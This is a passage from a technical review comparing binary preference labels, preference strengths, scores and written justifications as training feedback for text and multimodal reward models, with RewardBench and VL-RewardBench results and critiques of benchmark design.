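Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia ran the first matched comparison of scores and preferences. Annotators read a prompt and two text responses and scored each response on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice in writing. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team averaged the three most similar preferences.

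Annotators' preferences mostly matched the differences in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had equal scores, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of feedback and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of text responses. The overall score averages four categories, but the table omits ordinary conversation, which is the easiest.

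| Training | Overall | Hard conversations | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Label, with strength as a margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Label, with strength as a weight | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scores for five qualities, regression | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness scores only, regression | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
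| Helpfulness scores, then labels weighted by strength | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Label only, as a written verdict | 90.0 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Justification, then the written verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |

Plain labels did 1.5 points worse than helpfulness scores. Weighting each label by the strength of the preference cut the gap to 0.3 points, which would be about nine pairs if every pair counted equally. The team concluded that the format hardly matters as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. However, the margin loss used the same strengths and did not improve results overall.

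Combining scores and comparisons worked best. The extra round of training doesn't explain this, because training on helpfulness scores and then on plain labels gave 92.7, slightly worse than training on the scores alone. The team then moved the combined model's parameters further in the direction they had moved during the second stage, which raised the score to 94.1.

The data were not perfectly matched. The team dropped 10% of the pairs because even the three closest judgements were too far apart, and then 22% of the rest because the average preference rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, measured by a kappa that penalizes large disagreements more. The Bradley–Terry models therefore trained on unusually clean labels and never on pairs of equally good responses, which regression can learn from because each response has a score.

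Preference strength made no measurable difference when the team trained a policy with DPO. The policy scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard with plain labels, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with weights, and each score had a margin of error of almost 3 points. The choice of algorithm mattered far more. With the same reward model, PPO reached 58.6 and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 85.0.

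### Why the justifications didn't help

The reward model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, compared with 91.5 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. A model that wrote only the verdict scored 90.0, so 1.5 points of the gap came from switching to written verdicts and the other 1.9 from adding justifications.

That drop came mainly from mathematics and code, where accuracy fell from 90.9% to 84.9%. On hard conversations, the category closest to the training data, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.2%, but it was only 71.7% with one justification per pair instead of up to three. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 general prompts and that annotators wrote freely, so a larger or more structured set of comments could give a different result.

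The experiment also tested only one use of comments, training a reward model to imitate them. Ji and colleagues used comments to produce better responses, which the experiment did not test.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, collected a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs with preference strengths and short justifications. Their best reward models that write a critique scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, two harder text benchmarks, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best Bradley–Terry models. The gain can't be attributed to the critiques alone, because the underlying models also differed. Critique training failed with the 70-billion-parameter model they used for Bradley–Terry, so they switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. Each judgement with a critique also took more than 100 times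 as much computation as a Bradley–Terry judgement.

### Forty base models and a much larger gap

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) used the same scores and preferences to train 40 smaller models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Regression beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench for 37 of the 40, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. The largest gap was for Falcon3-10B, which scored 85.9% with regression and 57.7% with Bradley–Terry.

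A gap that large looks more like failed training than a weakness of binary labels. Fourteen of the 40 Bradley–Terry models scored below 60%, where guessing would score 50%. The same labels had produced a score of 91.5 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Ahrabian and colleagues also report more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry.

The two methods also had different amounts of training. The Bradley–Terry models went through 6,766 pairs once in batches of 64, for about 106 updates, including 20 for warm-up. The regression models went through about 20,000 scored responses twice, for more than 600 updates. RewardBench requires one number per response, so the team also used binary human preferences from a validation set to choose the weights for combining the regression models' five predicted scores.

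Ahrabian and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that the gap shrinks with stronger base models, which would explain why it was small at 70 billion parameters. They name Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B as examples, but the gaps for these were 10.4 and 15.8 points, one below the average and one above it. The smallest gaps were mostly for tiny models that did badly with both methods. The study is still useful to developers with a small model and a small dataset, who may find regression much easier to get working.

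On generated videos, by contrast, comparisons produced more accurate reward models than scores did. Liu, Liu and colleagues had annotators both score and compare the same videos, then trained reward models on increasing shares of the data. Accuracy rose with more data for both methods, but Bradley–Terry models trained on the comparisons beat regression models trained on the scores at every size, so a shortage of scores is unlikely to be the reason. Perhaps people score written answers more consistently than they score motion, which is where regression did worst. No experiment has tested that explanation.

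### How much a label reveals about the majority

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* compares the formats by how much information they hold. Its analysis uses the HelpSteer3 data and a simple classifier, logistic regression, which predicts the response that most annotators preferred. The classifier first receives one annotator's binary label, then also that annotator's strength rating, and then also the written reasoning. The information that each addition provides is

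$$I(Y;X\mid Z) = \text{CE}(Y\mid Z) - \text{CE}(Y\mid X,Z)$$

where $Y$ is the majority preference, $Z$ is what the classifier already has, $X$ is the addition, and CE is the classifier's average error in bits on annotations it hasn't trained on.

The binary label held most of the information, and the strength and reasoning added little. In another test, where the classifier predicted the strength of the preference, the reasoning added 0.89 bits beyond the label, out of a possible 1.58 for three levels of strength. Reasoning shuffled between annotators added about zero.

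The design of the main test favours binary labels, because the target is a majority of binary labels that includes the one the classifier receives. If three annotators all flip coins, each one's label still matches the majority 75% of the time, which counts as 0.19 bits of information even though the labels are random. When annotators are careful, other feedback can add little to the label. For example, if 95% of labels match the majority and each response wins half the time, the label provides 0.71 bits, and preference strength and comments together can add at most 0.29.

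The test also used a small language model to reduce each comment to 384 numbers, which may not preserve a detail such as "5 mg, not 50 mg". The survey argues that using one kind of classifier for every format keeps the comparison fair, but comments can lose much of their information in such a classifier, whereas binary labels lose none.

The figure of 0.89 bits may also be too high. Annotators wrote their reasoning to justify the strength they had just chosen, so a comment that opens with "Response 1 is much better" reveals the strength without explaining it. Pooling the four kinds of task may also have raised the figure a little, since it was between 0.72 and 0.86 within each kind. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that the annotators of multilingual tasks, who worked for a different company, gave weaker preferences than the others. In the pooled data, a comment that mentions Korean grammar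 is therefore some evidence of a weak preference.

The survey also tested whether comments point towards better responses. It compared the difference between the comments on two responses with the difference between the responses themselves, representing both differences as vectors. Their average cosine similarity was 0.07, compared with 0.00 after shuffling, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The link is real but weak, and it could arise because comments quote the responses.

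None of these tests measures how well a comment identifies the fault to correct, and the survey's conclusion applies only to recovering the general direction of a preference.

### Strong multimodal reward models trained on comparisons

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest multimodal equivalent of the test with justifications. They trained several kinds of reward model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 200,000 or so preference pairs, with GPT-4o writing the critiques and reasoning where a method needed them:

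| Reward model | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Puts out a number, Bradley–Terry | 64.5% | 75.6% |
| Writes a critique, then scores it | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| Writes only which response is better | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Writes long reasoning, then a verdict | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 82.2% | 71.4% |

The critiques made the reward model much worse on VL-RewardBench and no better on Multimodal RewardBench. Long reasoning with reinforcement learning did best on Multimodal RewardBench, with its largest leads on safety and code, but plain Bradley–Terry did best on VL-RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues chose the plain version because it is simple and takes little compute to run. They note that an earlier critique-based model did slightly better with critiques written by people, so poor AI critiques may explain part of the result.

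Their final model, BaseReward, trained on 2.8 million plain preference pairs, some of them text-only. It scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, 10 points above the best earlier reward model in their comparison. Some of that lead may come from overlap between its training data and the benchmark. One of BaseReward's seven training datasets was RLAIF-V, and Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs overlap with it. Their models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on those pairs, while models that had never trained on it scored 60% to 64%. If BaseReward benefited equally, the overlap would add 4 to 5 points to its score, a little under half of its lead.

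A reward model can learn from comparisons that nobody has labelled. Li, Fan and colleagues trained one to prefer real web captions over altered copies. Its largest version adds a few thousand trainable parameters to Qwen3-VL-32B, which stays fixed. They used labelled data only to choose which layer of Qwen the reward model reads. This version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o, and was about level with GPT-4o on two other benchmarks.

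GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is a modest standard for a model from October 2026. Qwen3-VL-32B itself, used as a judge without this training, scored 64.6% on one of those other benchmarks, while the new reward model scored 59.9%. Much of the ability was evidently already in Qwen, and the comparisons were an efficient way to extract it.

Li, Fan and colleagues also compared 15,000 altered-caption pairs with 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, using the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. On the VL-RewardBench pairs that don't overlap with RLAIF-V, accuracy was 74.7% with the altered captions and 67.2% with RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V reached 72.7% when all of Qwen's parameters were adjusted rather than only the small set added to it. However, the altered captions were more than twice as long as the RLAIF-V text, so the comparison didn't control for the amount of text. RLAIF-V's labels also come from AI models, so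 the test doesn't show that altered captions can replace human judgements.

### Why tests made of pairs favour models trained on pairs

All of these benchmarks test whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, which is what Bradley–Terry training optimizes it to do. They don't measure whether the model can tell how much better that response is, which is the information graded feedback adds.

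In the medicine label example, two reward models can both score 100% on the three pairs and still disagree about which model is better. Suppose the first puts the correct dose 100 points ahead of the wrong one and each nicer caption 0.2 points ahead, while the second puts the better response 1 point ahead in every pair. In total over the three pairs, the first puts the model that reads the label correctly 99.6 points ahead, and the second puts the model that writes nicer captions 1 point ahead.

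Pairwise tests also don't measure whether a score means anything by itself. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that scores from their regression models usually stayed within the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Rewards from their best Bradley–Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on the same benchmark. A fixed cut-off score would therefore suit only the regression model, although it was slightly less accurate on pairs.

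The choice of test pairs can add to binary labels' advantage, because benchmark builders often remove ties and disputed pairs, leaving the cases where a binary label is most adequate. But the advantage has limits, since regression matched or beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench despite its pairwise format.

RewardBench has other faults that matter when methods differ by a point or two. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that the better mathematics answers have their results in a box and the worse ones under a heading, so a reward model can tell them apart by layout. GPT-4 also chose the winners in some of the hard conversations. The best reward model from the 2024 experiment was within about 2 points of a leading rival on conversations that people labelled, but 11 to 19 points behind on those that GPT-4 labelled.

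The same reward model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored only 70.7% on RM-Bench. It scored 48.0% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response is longer or has more elaborate formatting, which is slightly worse than guessing. A lead of 0.3 points on RewardBench is therefore poor evidence that one kind of feedback is better than another.

A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee better outputs either. Li, Fan and colleagues trained another small reward model on a policy's own correct and incorrect outputs, sorted by automatic checks. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two models trained on altered captions. When each reward model picked the best of 16 captions for an image, only the lowest-scoring one reduced hallucination. The captions it picked were 5.1 percentage points less likely to mention an absent object than the policy's default captions.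 The same automatic check supplied the training labels and measured this result, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error.

### The multimodal tests that are missing

Few matched tests use multimodal data, and each leaves something important uncontrolled or unmeasured:

| Comparison | Data | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels against scores, Liu, Liu and colleagues | Generated videos | Whether the better reward model trains a better generator |
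| Comparisons against pass-or-fail marks, Lian and colleagues | Generated videos | The test measured agreement, not the effect on training |
| Labels with and without critiques, Zhang and colleagues | Responses about images | Whether critiques written by people would help |
| Plain against comment-based pairs, Ji and colleagues | Images, video and audio | How much of the gain comes from the new responses |

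None of these studies tested whether recording the strength of a human preference helps with images, video or sound, although Nvidia's text experiments suggest that adding it takes little extra effort. No study compared labels and scores on the same sound data. The amount of annotation is also measured in pairs or responses, not hours of work. Annotators watch one video to score a clip but two to make a comparison, so the format that is more accurate per pair may not be the better one per hour.

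In a more complete test, the same annotators would give labels, preference strengths, scores and comments on the same clips, in varying order so that one kind of judgement doesn't always influence the next. Developers would then train a policy on each kind of feedback, and other people would judge the policies' outputs, including how serious the remaining errors are.

Such a test would also need a control without useful feedback, because DPO can reduce errors even when the pairs are picked at random. Li, Fan and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of a policy's own captions. The share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 44.6% to 41.2% with randomly picked pairs, to 41.4% with pairs from automatic checks, and to 39.0% with pairs picked by a reward model.
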